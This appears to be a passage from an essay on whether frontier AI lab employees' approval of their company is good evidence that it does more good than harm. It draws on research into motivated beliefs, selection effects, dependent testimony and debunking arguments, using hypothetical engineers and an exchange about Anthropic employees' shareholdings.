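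Suppose α is 0.1 and the news is that θ is −10. If everyone else accepts the news and stops, a person who accepts it can stop too and has nothing to dread. If everyone else carries on, that person expects a payoff of −9 even if they stop. Accepting the news then means living with that expectation, which gives them a reason to join their colleagues in denial. Bénabou finds the opposite when colleagues' excessive optimism is useful to a person, as when the project is too poor to justify their own effort but they still benefit from other people's. The bad news is then easier to accept, and denial tends to limit itself.

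A researcher who thinks a lab's work could end in catastrophe, and who can't stop it alone, resembles the first case. But a catastrophe would also hit people outside the company, so this fear gives outsiders a motive for denial too. To explain why staff approve more than outsiders, the mechanism has to rely on losses that fall mainly on staff, such as their livelihoods, shares or reputations. In Bénabou's model, subordinates also tend to take their beliefs from those above them, because managers' choices affect subordinates more than the reverse. This applies to realism as well as denial, so a frank founder could make a whole company more realistic.

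Bénabou collects real cases. The official investigation of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 blamed NASA's "strong cultural bias and its optimistic organizational thinking". NASA is a public agency whose employees own no shares in it, so an organisation's staff can become too optimistic together without it making them rich. Before the financial crisis of 2008, mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They risked their own money, so they probably believed what their industry said about house prices. We can't tell from this comparison whether their pay or their colleagues convinced them, or whether people who already trusted the housing market were more likely to take such jobs.

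### Evidence

Employees also watch what the company does. Suppose a careful company would postpone a release after a worrying safety test two times out of three, and a reckless one would do so one time in three. A recruit who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be 67 per cent confident that the company is careful if it postpones, and 33 per cent if it goes ahead. This is learning, because a careful company is more likely to postpone than a reckless one. It can still lead to a false conclusion, since a reckless company sometimes postpones too.

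Before the test, the recruit has no reason to expect their opinion to improve, because the two possible results are equally likely and average out at 50 per cent. Someone who can predict that a year at the company will improve their opinion of it should therefore either raise that opinion now or suspect that something other than evidence will cause the change. A rise in approval across a whole intake of recruits would not prove bias, though, because they all watch the same company and would all revise their opinions upwards if it behaved better than they expected.

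Employees may find it hard to tell whether a belief comes from evidence or from comfort. Mayraz points out that his formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, with the payoff in place of the evidence. An employee whose odds double because they own shares ends up with the same belief as if the odds had doubled because the company postponed a risky release. The optimists in his model also respond correctly to real news, so an employee who does so may still be biased. If the company goes ahead with the release and this halves the odds, an employee whose shares had raised their confidence from 50 to 67 per cent comes back down to 50, while a disinterested colleague who started at 50 falls to 33.

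Dangerous jobs were the original example of self-deception, but they also provide evidence that workers learn. Econlib, an online economics library, describes a survey of 496 workers in which 24 per cent of those in the safest industries thought their jobs were dangerous, compared with all of those in the most hazardous. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites an earlier finding that workers' perceptions of risk rose with the actual risk in their industry, and that those who perceived risks earned extra pay for them. If the wish to feel safe had overwhelmed the evidence, workers in the most dangerous industries would not have been the most likely to call their jobs dangerous. But workers could rank the jobs correctly and still underestimate the risk of each, so these findings limit the size of the bias without ruling it out.

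People at frontier labs have a harder thing to learn than factory workers do. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observes that factory workers see injuries and can quit if they don't like what they find. Lab employees can see whether managers keep promises or listen to objections, but not what would have happened to the world without the company. So they may have excellent evidence that the company is careful, but hardly any about whether a careful company in the AI race does more good than harm.

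### Before the first day

A stake can affect beliefs as soon as a person acquires it, which may be well before they start work. Mayraz gives the example of optimistic parents who learn which of two schools their child will attend. They have learned nothing about how good the school is, but they now want it to be the better one, so they think more highly of it. Signing a contract with a lab could have the same effect.

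Mayraz's 2008 version of *Priors and Desires* goes further, with beliefs shifting when a person merely contemplates a choice. Someone who imagines going on a picnic becomes more hopeful about the weather, which makes the picnic more attractive. If they imagine staying at home, the weather no longer matters and the hope fades. An optimist may therefore find that either plan seems right once they lean towards it. Similarly, if an applicant is torn between a lab and a university, their opinion of the lab when they accept its offer could depend partly on which future they had been picturing.

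*Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, 2024) offers field evidence that beliefs shift as a job approaches. It studied American employees whose employers had set a date for them to return to their workplaces during the COVID-19 pandemic. The closer the date, the more optimistic the employees were, in relative terms, about the added risk of infection at work and about how ill it would make them. The distortion was larger among people with more to fear from an infection. The University of Michigan School of Information, where Cohn works, reports that the study surveyed more than 3,800 people and that those due back soon were also more pessimistic about the risks of working from home. Lower infection rates where they lived are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, since those should have made them less worried about both settings.

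Employees in the study did not choose their return dates, so the study avoids much of the sorting that complicates comparisons between lab staff and outsiders. But these employees already had their jobs and were managing a fear about their own health. The study supports the idea that people can change a belief before the event that gives them a reason to hold it, but it provides little evidence about how much a large salary would change an applicant's opinion of a company's effect on the world.

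Jay Bailey was applying to a frontier lab, and lost interest in the job after promising to donate the extra pay. He says he still can't feel the pull of the money when he thinks about the job on its own, and notices it only when he compares the job with and without the pay. Other applicants who feel indifferent to money could be mistaken in the same way.

The pay affected Bailey's choice, but that doesn't mean it changed his opinion of the company. To detect such a change, he would have had to write down how likely he thought the company was to be net positive, both before and after he made the promise. One of his worries about joining a lab was that he would wrongly come to believe that making AI safe was not so hard. Giving away the money would protect him from that only to the extent that the money was the cause, and an applicant who reads the company's papers and has friends on its staff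 may already have begun to absorb their views.

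## Judging how much the number of agreeing staff counts

Suppose a survey finds that nine in ten employees of a frontier lab think the company is net positive. Even if one employee's approval is some evidence that they are right, the approval of thousands is not necessarily overwhelming evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the same survey result would be if the company were doing harm.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A listener should multiply their odds on the claim by this ratio, so someone who starts at even odds and learns something with a ratio of 3 should end at three to one, or 75 per cent. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

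### What another voice adds

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but anyone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. A rumour likewise becomes no more credible when more people repeat it.

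Let X and Y stand for two employees' approval of the company, G for the claim that it is net positive, and H for the claim that it isn't. The likelihood ratio for both approvals together is

P(X and Y | G) / P(X and Y | H) = [P(X | G) / P(X | H)] × [P(Y | X, G) / P(Y | X, H)].

The last bracket measures how much Y's agreement adds for a listener who already knows X's opinion. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing, even if Y agrees only 80 or 40 per cent of the time. For Y to count, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right. An engineer at a lab could meet this condition by reading the results of a safety test herself, or by testing a colleague's reasons against objections the colleague had missed.

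The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners could assume experts are independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their views from the same third person. The assumption is even less safe for people who share an employer and read the same internal documents.

Other philosophers think Goldman goes too far. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that his principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey made a related case in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with the example of a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad checks the answer first, or just makes sure that Beth is good at logic, his agreement gives an observer some extra support for it, even though he got it from her. Lackey accepts that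 he adds nothing if he copies blindly, but she attributes this to his irrationality, so she sees no need for a rule that dependent opinions don't count.

Barnett replies with an imaginary case in which millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts. The method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies it. These people are all rational and may never have met, but the millionth verdict adds nothing to the first, because everyone who uses the method must reach the same one. On Barnett's account, a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. Chad's checking counts only if he might have found a mistake and changed the answer. Barnett therefore agrees with Lackey about the careful copier but keeps the rule she rejects.

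Barnett's test suits a frontier lab because it applies even when employees haven't copied their views from each other. Thousands of employees may have concluded honestly and independently that a careful company should be among the leaders in AI. But if they all used the same argument, and people who reject it don't apply, their agreement was predictable. A listener should then judge the argument and mostly ignore how many employees accept it.

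Agreement between two people can be much stronger evidence when they judge independently than when one copies the other. If each is right five times in six and one always copies the other, their agreement should leave a listener 83 per cent confident. If they judge independently, it should leave the listener 96 per cent confident, because out of 36 cases they will on average both be right in 25 and both be wrong in one. Agreement can be stronger evidence still when the two tend to make different kinds of mistakes. Agreement between a safety researcher and a salesperson may therefore be worth more than agreement between two safety researchers, if each would notice failings that the other would miss.

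### Staff hired for their belief

Some invented numbers show what hiring does to the value of a headcount. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people qualified to work at a lab would think it net positive if it is, and 40 per cent would think so if it isn't. We ask 100 of them, chosen at random, and 60 approve. Each approver multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each doubter divides them by the same amount, so the likelihood ratio is

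1.5⁶⁰ / 1.5⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300.

A listener who had given the company a 1 per cent chance of being net positive should now give it 97 per cent. But this assumes the 100 opinions are independent. If the same people belong to ten circles of friends, everyone in a circle shares one opinion, and six circles approve, the ratio is only 1.5², or 2.25.

Now suppose that the lab hires 100 people from this pool and accepts only believers. All of its staff then approve whether or not the company is net positive, so the ratio is 1, even if each of them thought the matter through alone. The useful information was the proportion of the pool that approves. Hiring only believers removes it from the staff's opinions, but the recruitment records may preserve some of it. To find 100 believers, the lab would have to approach about 167 people if it is net positive and about 250 if it isn't, so the number of people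 it passed over for their doubts would be better evidence than the number it hired.

Real companies don't sort this strictly. Suppose that a believer is six times as likely as a doubter to end up on the staff. This is not an extreme assumption, since the threshold model produced nearly as strong a tilt when belief accounted for only half of people's inclination to join. Approval among staff would then be 90 per cent at a net positive company and 80 per cent at a harmful one. If we ask 100 employees at random and 90 approve, the ratio is

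(0.9/0.8)⁹⁰ × (0.1/0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 39.

That is still good evidence, but a listener who treated these employees as a random sample of qualified people would calculate 1.5⁸⁰, which is more than 100 trillion. To calculate 39, the listener has to know how strong the sorting was. If believers were 13.5 times as likely to end up on the staff, a harmful company would also have 90 per cent approval. A listener who doesn't know whether the factor is 6 or 13.5 therefore learns very little from hearing that nine in ten employees agree.

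### Doubters who come round

Some people join a lab for the research or the salary despite having doubts about the company. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 80 per cent of them come to approve of the company if it is net positive and 40 per cent do if it isn't. Each person who comes to approve then gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the company being net positive, and each person who still doubts gives a ratio of one third. If only pay changes their minds, the same proportion come to approve whether or not the company is net positive, and both ratios are 1.

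Pay and evidence could also both change people's minds. Suppose pay persuades half the doubters at each company, while the rest respond to what they see, as before.

| Person the listener hears from | Probability if net positive | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer chosen at random from the qualified pool | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Believer at a lab that hires only believers | 100% | 100% | 1 |
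| Doubter who converts because of evidence | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Doubter who sees the same evidence and still doubts | 20% | 60% | 1/3 |
| Doubter who converts, where only pay changes minds | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Doubter who converts, where pay wins over half | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| Doubter who still doubts, where pay wins over half | 10% | 30% | 1/3 |

In this example, pay reduces the value of a convert's testimony from 2 to 1.3 but doesn't change the value of a remaining doubter's testimony. Anyone who still doubts was not swayed by the pay, so only the evidence can explain the difference between the two companies.

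An employee who came to believe in the company after receiving shares can be better evidence about it than one who always believed, though many people would trust the second more. The employee who always believed had decided before seeing how the company behaved, and the lab would have hired such a person however it behaved. The convert's opinion depended at least partly on what the company did. This concerns only what a listener can infer, and leaves open whether the cause of the convert's belief discredits it.

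People who believed in the company from the start can still be useful evidence, because they too can change their minds. If 95 per cent of them would keep their faith in a good company and 80 per cent would in a harmful one, someone who still believes gives a ratio of about 1.2, and someone who has lost faith gives a ratio of one quarter. Converts are better evidence than initial believers when hiring has already made people's initial opinions uninformative. But in a random sample of the qualified pool, a convert's initial doubt would itself have been evidence against the company, with a ratio of two thirds. Multiplying that by the ratio of 2 for the later conversion gives 1.3 for the convert's whole history, slightly less than the 1.5 for an initial believer.

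We also need to know how easily a person could have been persuaded. Barnett suggests asking how likely they were to accept a good argument and how likely they were to accept a bad one. If a charismatic founder could have talked a recruit into anything, the recruit's agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the founder's own opinion. If ten recruits all came to agree because of the same delayed release, their agreement may not be much stronger evidence than one recruit's.

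Counting only the converts is also a mistake. If ten doubters join and six come round, the ratio is 2⁶/3⁴, or 0.79. This is slight evidence against the company, even though most of the doubters now support it, because a good company would have won over about eight. Introducing a journalist to one sincere convert shows even less, because a lab that was doing harm and had hired 50 doubters would still have about 20 converts to choose from. The problem is worse when unconvinced doubters leave, because a count of current staff misses them.

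### Whether listeners allow for selection

People tend to neglect selection even when someone has explained it to them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested this on 192 people in a Berlin laboratory, using an investment game based on Jehiel's theory of how investors learn from businesses that others chose to open. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, and investors saw only one of the dice before deciding. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40. Participants knew all of this, so in principle they could work out that investing was worthwhile only when they saw a 9 or a 10, which happens 20 per cent of the time.

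They could also look at the results of projects that other members of their group had invested in after seeing a different die. If an investor's die shows a 6, the true chance of success is 15 per cent. But if the others invest only when their own die shows at least 6, then 30 per cent of the projects on record with this investor's number will have succeeded, which is just enough to make a bad investment look worthwhile.

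Participants who saw the results of every project, including those nobody had chosen, invested 28 per cent of the time in the last five rounds. Those who saw only the chosen projects invested 8 percentage points more. In another version, a computer that could see all three dice replaced one member of each group and invested only in successes. The remaining people invested 14 percentage points more than those who had seen every result. As Jehiel had predicted, better judgement by some investors made the others more overoptimistic. Even people who saw every result invested more than 20 per cent of the time, which suggests that people also had other reasons to invest too much, but those reasons should have been equally common in every version.

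Barron and colleagues then ran a simpler game online, with 1,000 people across its versions. They compared what each person invested with what that person chose when told the correct probabilities, and when told the probabilities someone ignoring selection would infer. On a scale where 1 means fully allowing for selection and 0 means ignoring it, the average in the main version was −0.09. People allowed for selection more when two dice determined success instead of three, but many still ignored it.

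A person who asks lab staff whether the company does good is in a harder position than these investors, because nobody tells them how the staff were recruited, so they are unlikely to allow for selection any better. One version of the laboratory game suggests a partial remedy. When everyone in a group saw the same die, the extra investment almost disappeared, because the investors could see what had attracted the others to a project. Similarly, applicants who ask employees why they joined, and not just whether they approve of the company, can check whether those reasons apply to themselves.

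### The dispute over philosophers of religion

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in their own profession. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites a survey in which 72.3 per cent of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6 per cent of other philosophers. A blog, What's Wrong with the World (2009), explained the gap by saying that the specialists understand the arguments for God best, so other philosophers are too confident in their atheism. Debunking Christianity (2015) quotes a post by Adriano Mannino that contrasts this "Expert Knowledge" hypothesis with a "Selection Bias" hypothesis. Lab employees and their critics could likewise disagree about whether employees' agreement reflects inside knowledge or selection.

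De Cruz surveyed 139 philosophers of religion, of whom 61.1 per cent were theists. Asked why they had specialised in the subject, 43.9 per cent mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience. That is good evidence of entry selection, but it doesn't settle whether the arguments that specialists encounter support theism. For that, we would want to know whether people who began on each side later changed their minds.

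Seventeen respondents had moved from religious belief to nonbelief or agnosticism, and thirteen had moved the other way. Although more people left belief than adopted it, the rates of conversion favour theism because more respondents started as believers. This comparison covers the 118 respondents whom De Cruz classed as theists, atheists or agnostics, and assumes that those she did not identify as former believers or former nonbelievers had never switched sides. On that basis, 12 of 86 initial believers (14 per cent) lost their belief, while 11 of 32 initial nonbelievers (34 per cent) became believers.

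Sorting could also have produced those rates. Philosophers who lose their faith have less reason to enter the field or stay in it than those who find faith. Some respondents also changed their minds as undergraduates, before they were specialists. If a lab published how many of its employees had come to approve of it, outsiders would have the same difficulties interpreting the number.

### Outside critics

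The opinions of people outside the field should be discounted too. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that many people have been too quick to conclude that the case for God must be weak because 66.95 per cent of philosophers in general accepted or leaned towards atheism in a 2020 survey. Treating the outside critics of frontier labs as neutral would be just as hasty, since sorting also affects who remains outside. An advocacy group that hires only opponents of the labs will be unanimous whether or not those opponents are right, so its unanimity also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

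Comparing the sizes of two unanimous camps can still be informative. In the example of 100 qualified people, suppose that the 60 who approve all join the lab and the 40 who doubt all become critics. Neither camp's unanimity is evidence of anything, but their relative sizes bring back the ratio of 3,300. In reality, a lab's headcount depends on its budget, the number of professional critics depends on who will fund them, and most qualified people belong to neither camp. A survey of people in neither camp would be more useful than another count of employees or critics, although it would have to include people who had turned down a job at the lab as well as those who never considered one.

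When two groups of experts disagree, Goldman would have a layperson ask how reliable each group's members are and how independently they think, so a small group can outweigh a large one. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not trust them more, partly because he assumes they depend more heavily on their leaders. Critics who all took their view of the labs from a few influential essays should therefore count as only a few independent opinions. The opinion of a former supporter who turned against a lab after watching its conduct may count for more than that of someone who always opposed it, for the same reason that a converted employee's opinion can count for more than a lifelong believer's.

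Money is one reason to discount the two sides unequally. Goldman cites a comparison of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies might have sponsored more promising drugs, so sorting could explain part of the gap. Most critics of frontier labs have nothing at stake comparable to an employee's shares. But some have salaries, donors and reputations that depend on the danger being real, and Goldman warns that a whole research community can exaggerate its evidence to attract funding. Outsiders find such a bias hard to detect because every researcher they consult in that community seems to confirm the findings.

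Goldman thinks the best way for a layperson to judge experts may be to check their past predictions. In his example, an expert predicts an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, and people there on that day can see whether it happens without knowing any astronomy. Employees and critics also make predictions that anyone can check later, such as whether a lab will keep a promise or delay a risky release. A good record would be a reason to trust someone's judgement of the company's character, but a weaker reason to trust their view of whether the company does more good than harm.

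## Deciding whether a belief's cause discredits the believer

Listeners often have to judge one employee's opinion without survey data. Suppose Maria, an engineer, doubted that her company was net positive when she joined but now believes it is. She owns $10 million in company shares, and many people would dismiss her opinion for that reason alone.

They would be relying on a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. For Maria, it goes like this:

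1. Maria's pay caused her to believe that the company is net positive.
2. She would have received the same pay if the company were doing harm.
3. So the cause of her belief has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.
4. A belief deserves less trust if its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.
5. So Maria's belief deserves less trust.

The conclusion is modest, since the company may still be net positive. Premise 2 is close to true. A scandal could lower the share price, but much of the harm a lab might do, such as speeding up its rivals, would leave the price unchanged or raise it.

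Premise 1 is about the causes of a belief, which differ from the reasons for it, though one thing can be both. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory both sustains the belief and justifies it. Maria's shares might explain her belief, but she would never offer them as a reason for it.

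### When the believer should worry

Taken literally, premise 4 would discredit nearly everyone. Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen's choice of university had no bearing on whether the distinction was sound, but it had apparently determined his view of it. Most people could tell a similar story about their politics or religion, and Vavova finds it absurd to conclude that all such beliefs are irrational.

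She also rejects the opposite view, which she attributes to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He held that people with good reasons for a belief can simply count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. But if you learn that a hypnotist made you believe Portland is the capital of Maine, you should start to doubt it.

To find a position in between, Vavova imagines an experiment. You watch a short video, then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. The evidence that they do seems overwhelming, so you buy your grandmother a dog. Then the experimenter writes to say that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to read the data that way, and that she can't tell you which half you were in. You can't dismiss this by reasoning that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you therefore escaped the priming. The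 experimenter can dismiss the possibility that she was primed herself, because she has no particular reason to think she was.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule, under which people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could satisfy that rule for all their beliefs at once, because setting them all aside would leave nothing to reason from.

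On this view, premise 4 should be amended to say that a belief deserves less trust to the extent that there is independent reason to think its cause has misled the believer. Maria has such a reason. In Mayraz's experiment, people's forecasts depended on what they stood to gain, which suggests that a stake can distort judgement, so she is closer to the participant than to the experimenter. She can't settle the worry by rechecking the case for the company, because her shares may be why she finds it convincing.

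How far Maria should revise her confidence in the company depends on how likely it is that her shares have distorted her judgement. Suppose she starts at 80 per cent. If the distortion is so bad that her judgement is no evidence either way, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If there is an even chance that this has happened, her confidence should fall to 65 per cent. A 30 per cent chance would put it at 71 per cent, and a 70 per cent chance at 59 per cent.

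These numbers are based on the assumption that Maria's shares make her unreliable, meaning that her opinion tracks the truth badly. A source of belief can also be anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, argue that unreliability calls for less confidence, in proportion to how bad it is, while someone who discovers that they are anti-reliable can only suspend judgement. Shares could make employees anti-reliable if taking fewer precautions made a lab more valuable, because staff would then have the most reason to approve of the lab when it least deserved approval. A listener who knew this would be better placed than Maria, because they could treat her approval as a bad sign.

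### Breaking one's own standards

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, offers a narrower test: whether the cause put the believer at risk of breaking their own standards of reasoning. He compares such a person to a pilot who calculates that her plane has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia. This lack of oxygen impairs judgement but often makes people feel confident and relaxed. The pilot should therefore trust her calculation less, even if it happens to be correct, and feeling clear-headed shouldn't reassure her. Maria's position is similar. Hardly anyone thinks that owning shares in a company is evidence that it is good for the world, so if the shares persuaded her, she reasoned badly by her own standards.

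Elga is more lenient when the cause changes a person's standards for weighing arguments. He imagines that Oxford and Harvard teach different standards, and that the students at each apply them perfectly. In Elga's view, a scholar who chose Oxford by coin toss can keep his belief and consider himself lucky. Immersion in a lab might change people's standards in a similar way. Maria may have arrived thinking that a theoretical argument for catastrophe was enough to condemn the company. After a year among engineers, she may have come to think that such arguments deserve little weight until experiments support them. If she applies her new standard consistently, Elga would see no special reason for her to doubt the result.

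He defends this with a story about twins. Their parents confess that they tossed a coin to decide which twin would receive a treatment that makes arguments for God more persuasive, and which would receive one with the opposite effect. The twin who got the first treatment can examine the evidence for the confession and accept it. She will still end up with some opinion about God, and she should believe that the coin helped produce it. If nobody could reasonably hold an opinion while believing that a coin toss helped produce it, then nobody could reasonably accept the confession, however good the proof.

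Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, thinks this is too lenient. He imagines two ways God might have given him his standards of reasoning. In the first, God chose the correct standards out of benevolence, and in the second, God tossed coins to choose among many coherent sets. Schechter couldn't prove to a sceptic in either case that his standards were correct, but he finds the second much more worrying, because if his standards were correct, nothing would explain why. He argues that people should usually become less confident when they find that they would be right only by coincidence.

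Maria can therefore ask why her colleagues adopted her new standard. If they adopted it because theoretical predictions had kept failing, that would help explain why it might be a good one. If they adopted it because it made their work easier to live with, it could be correct only by luck. Elga and Schechter's disagreement matters more for immersion than for pay, since neither would defend a belief that someone holds because of money and against their own standards.

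According to Vavova, White suspects that a belief's history does not by itself undermine the belief. On this account, Cohen should be troubled that equally able philosophers disagree with him, however he came by his view. Maria should likewise worry about well-informed people who think her company does harm, not about her shares. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissent would be no comfort. Similarly, if everyone qualified to judge frontier labs owned shares in one, Maria would face no dissent but would still have reason to worry about her shares.

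Even if the question is so hard that reasonable people can disagree about it, that doesn't make Maria's answer as good as anyone's. Vavova accepts that two people might rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, perhaps because one prefers simple theories and the other prefers theories that explain more. But wishful thinking can still lead either of them to a conclusion that their own standards don't support.

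In some cases the suspicion is too weak to justify dropping the belief. Yarandi (2023) calls these "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* and argues that they give the believer a practical reason to do something about the suspicion. A recruit with a small grant of shares might be in this position. She could keep her belief for now and ask a friend who dislikes the company to go through her reasons with her.

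### Approval that came before the pay

Three years before applying, Daniel, another imaginary engineer at the same lab, wrote on his blog that the company was 80 per cent likely to be net positive. He now owns as many shares as Maria, and his estimate is still 80 per cent. Premise 1 of the debunking argument is false in his case, because money that he did not yet have, and did not expect, can't have caused him to form the belief. If the company had turned him down, he would presumably still believe it. His reasons are as good or bad as they were when he wrote the post.

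A journalist who visits the company meets a biased sample of people. An equally able engineer may have read the same material as Daniel, put the chance at 20 per cent and gone to work elsewhere, where the journalist won't meet her. The journalist should therefore look for people like her, but has not yet found any fault in Daniel's reasoning. Daniel can't treat his colleagues' agreement as confirmation of his view, because the same sorting brought them to the company.

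Critics could answer that Daniel's earlier belief had causes too. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses psychological research suggesting that people's cultural background drives their attitudes to politically contentious scientific questions such as global warming. Roughly, people assess the evidence to fit the political beliefs they already have. If Daniel's friends all admired the company, we could replace pay with his friends in premise 1 and make the same argument.

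That would be a fair challenge, but it would have nothing to do with his shares and would apply equally to a critic whose friends all despise the company. To favour one of them, we would need an independent reason to think the other's social circle was more misleading. In Vavova's example, if the leading philosopher at Harvard had been very charismatic and his counterpart at Oxford a bore, Cohen could reasonably have suspected that Harvard students were more likely to have been swayed by a teacher's charm. Daniel could similarly point out that his friends argued constantly while the critics he knew deferred to one famous writer, but he could not cite his friends being right about the company.

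Hopes of a career are harder to rule out as a cause. Jay Bailey found that the salary had been attracting him to a lab before he had an offer, and Daniel may have been hoping for such a job when he wrote his post. The prospect of pay could then have caused his belief, and premise 1 would be true in a slightly different form. To rule this out, we would need to know when he first hoped to work at a lab as well as when he applied. A favourable post from his years as a medical student would be better evidence against this than one from his years as a machine-learning student.

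Another objection is that Daniel's optimism should itself worry him. If his 80 per cent was the highest estimate among ten equally able friends, it is probably too optimistic, for the same reason that people tend to overrate the options they choose. Daniel therefore has a reason to lower it that doesn't depend on any argument about the company. He could keep more of his optimism if he knew something that his friends didn't, as insiders sometimes do.

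I think this objection is correct, but it does not make the shares any more suspicious. Daniel would have had the same reason to lower his estimate if he had become a schoolteacher. If he had already come down to 65 per cent out of respect for his friends' opinions, taking the job would give him no reason to go lower.

The most serious objection is that pay can sustain a belief it did not create. Daniel's 80 per cent confidence amounts to odds of four to one. Suppose the company then abandons a safety commitment, and that he would once have thought this four times as likely of a harmful company as of a good one. His odds should fall to even, or 50 per cent. If he stays at 80 because lowering his confidence would make him uncomfortable about his wealth, then pay explains why he still holds the belief, even though it did not cause it, and the debunking argument applies to his present belief.

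Comparing Daniel's old blog post with his present opinion would not reveal this, because pay would have kept his opinion from changing. An unchanged opinion is reassuring only if nothing has happened since that should have changed it. We would learn more by asking Daniel what he thought when the company dropped its commitment, and whether he had said beforehand that he would see such a step as a bad sign.

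### Evidence that came with the job

When evidence changes an employee's mind, the argument fails at premise 2. If Maria came to trust the company because she saw it postpone a risky release, the cause of her belief is connected to its truth, since a reckless company would have been less likely to postpone it.

It doesn't matter that she saw this only because she took the job. If a fire alarm sends you out of a windowless office and you see rain, you have good reason to believe it is raining, even though the alarm is no evidence about the weather. Vavova makes a similar point about Cohen. If he had learned how charismatic teachers sway their students from a psychology class that only Oxford offered, he could still use that knowledge to judge whether Oxford or Harvard students were more at risk.

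The postponed release is evidence that the company is careful, but not that a careful company does more good than harm. If Maria went straight from the first claim to the second, owning shares could have made her more willing to do so. The debunking argument might therefore apply to that inference but not to her belief that the company is careful.

Pay and evidence can also each be enough on their own to make someone approve. Maria's evidence might fully justify her approval, while her shares would have made her approve even if the evidence had been bad. In that case she has good reasons, but a listener learns nothing from her approval alone and would have to hear those reasons.

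### What the employee knows and what the listener knows

An employee and a listener can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same person. For example, when Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, a reader asked why he was comfortable accepting shares, since someone in that job might one day conclude that a model was unsafe to release and would lose a great deal of money by saying so. The reader later added that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are unclear, which is why society prefers powerful people not to have extreme conflicts of interest.

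Another Anthropic employee, who also owned shares, replied that the shares had little effect on their own decisions. The employee had perhaps never thought about the shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. Promising half of them to charity had felt easy, and the employee thought that someone steered by the shares' value would have tried harder to reduce the tax on them. In the employee's view, colleagues and social life distorted people's views far more, and choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered at least ten times as much as the shares.

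The first of these reasons is the weakest, because the debunking argument is about influences that people don't notice. As another reader objected, never consciously thinking about a loss is poor evidence that it has no effect. Arguing for measures that would cost the company money is better evidence, since colleagues could confirm it. The neglected tax planning shows that the employee isn't preoccupied with money, but in Mayraz's model a stake can distort a belief without that preoccupation.

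The employee's point about colleagues is both a defence and a concession. If social life distorts opinions at the company more than shares do, we can replace pay with colleagues in premise 1, and the employee's approval may deserve even less trust than the original argument suggested. One participant sensibly concluded that staff should both refuse shares and plan how to deal with the influence of the people around them.

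Giving shares away doesn't remove the conflict either. The employee acknowledged that money promised to charity still causes bias. But colleagues with similar ideas about charity owned far more shares, so even without any shares, the employee would have had about 99 per cent as much altruistic reason to want the company to succeed. This is a good argument that refusing the shares would have changed little. It also implies that a generous employee with no shares may not be a disinterested witness.

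Anthropic's matching scheme can leave charities with more riding on the company's share price than the employee who donates to them. According to a participant in the exchange, the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. If such an employee owns $10 million of shares and promises half, charities stand to receive $20 million. If the share price then halves and the match falls with it, the employee loses $2.5 million and the charities lose $10 million. An employee who cares deeply about those charities could be biased more by the donation than by the shares they keep.

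When challenged, the employee accepted that hidden bias was a real risk and that outsiders could reasonably suspect it. They still claimed to be justified in trusting their own judgement, but granted that readers, who knew much less about them, were entitled not to trust it.

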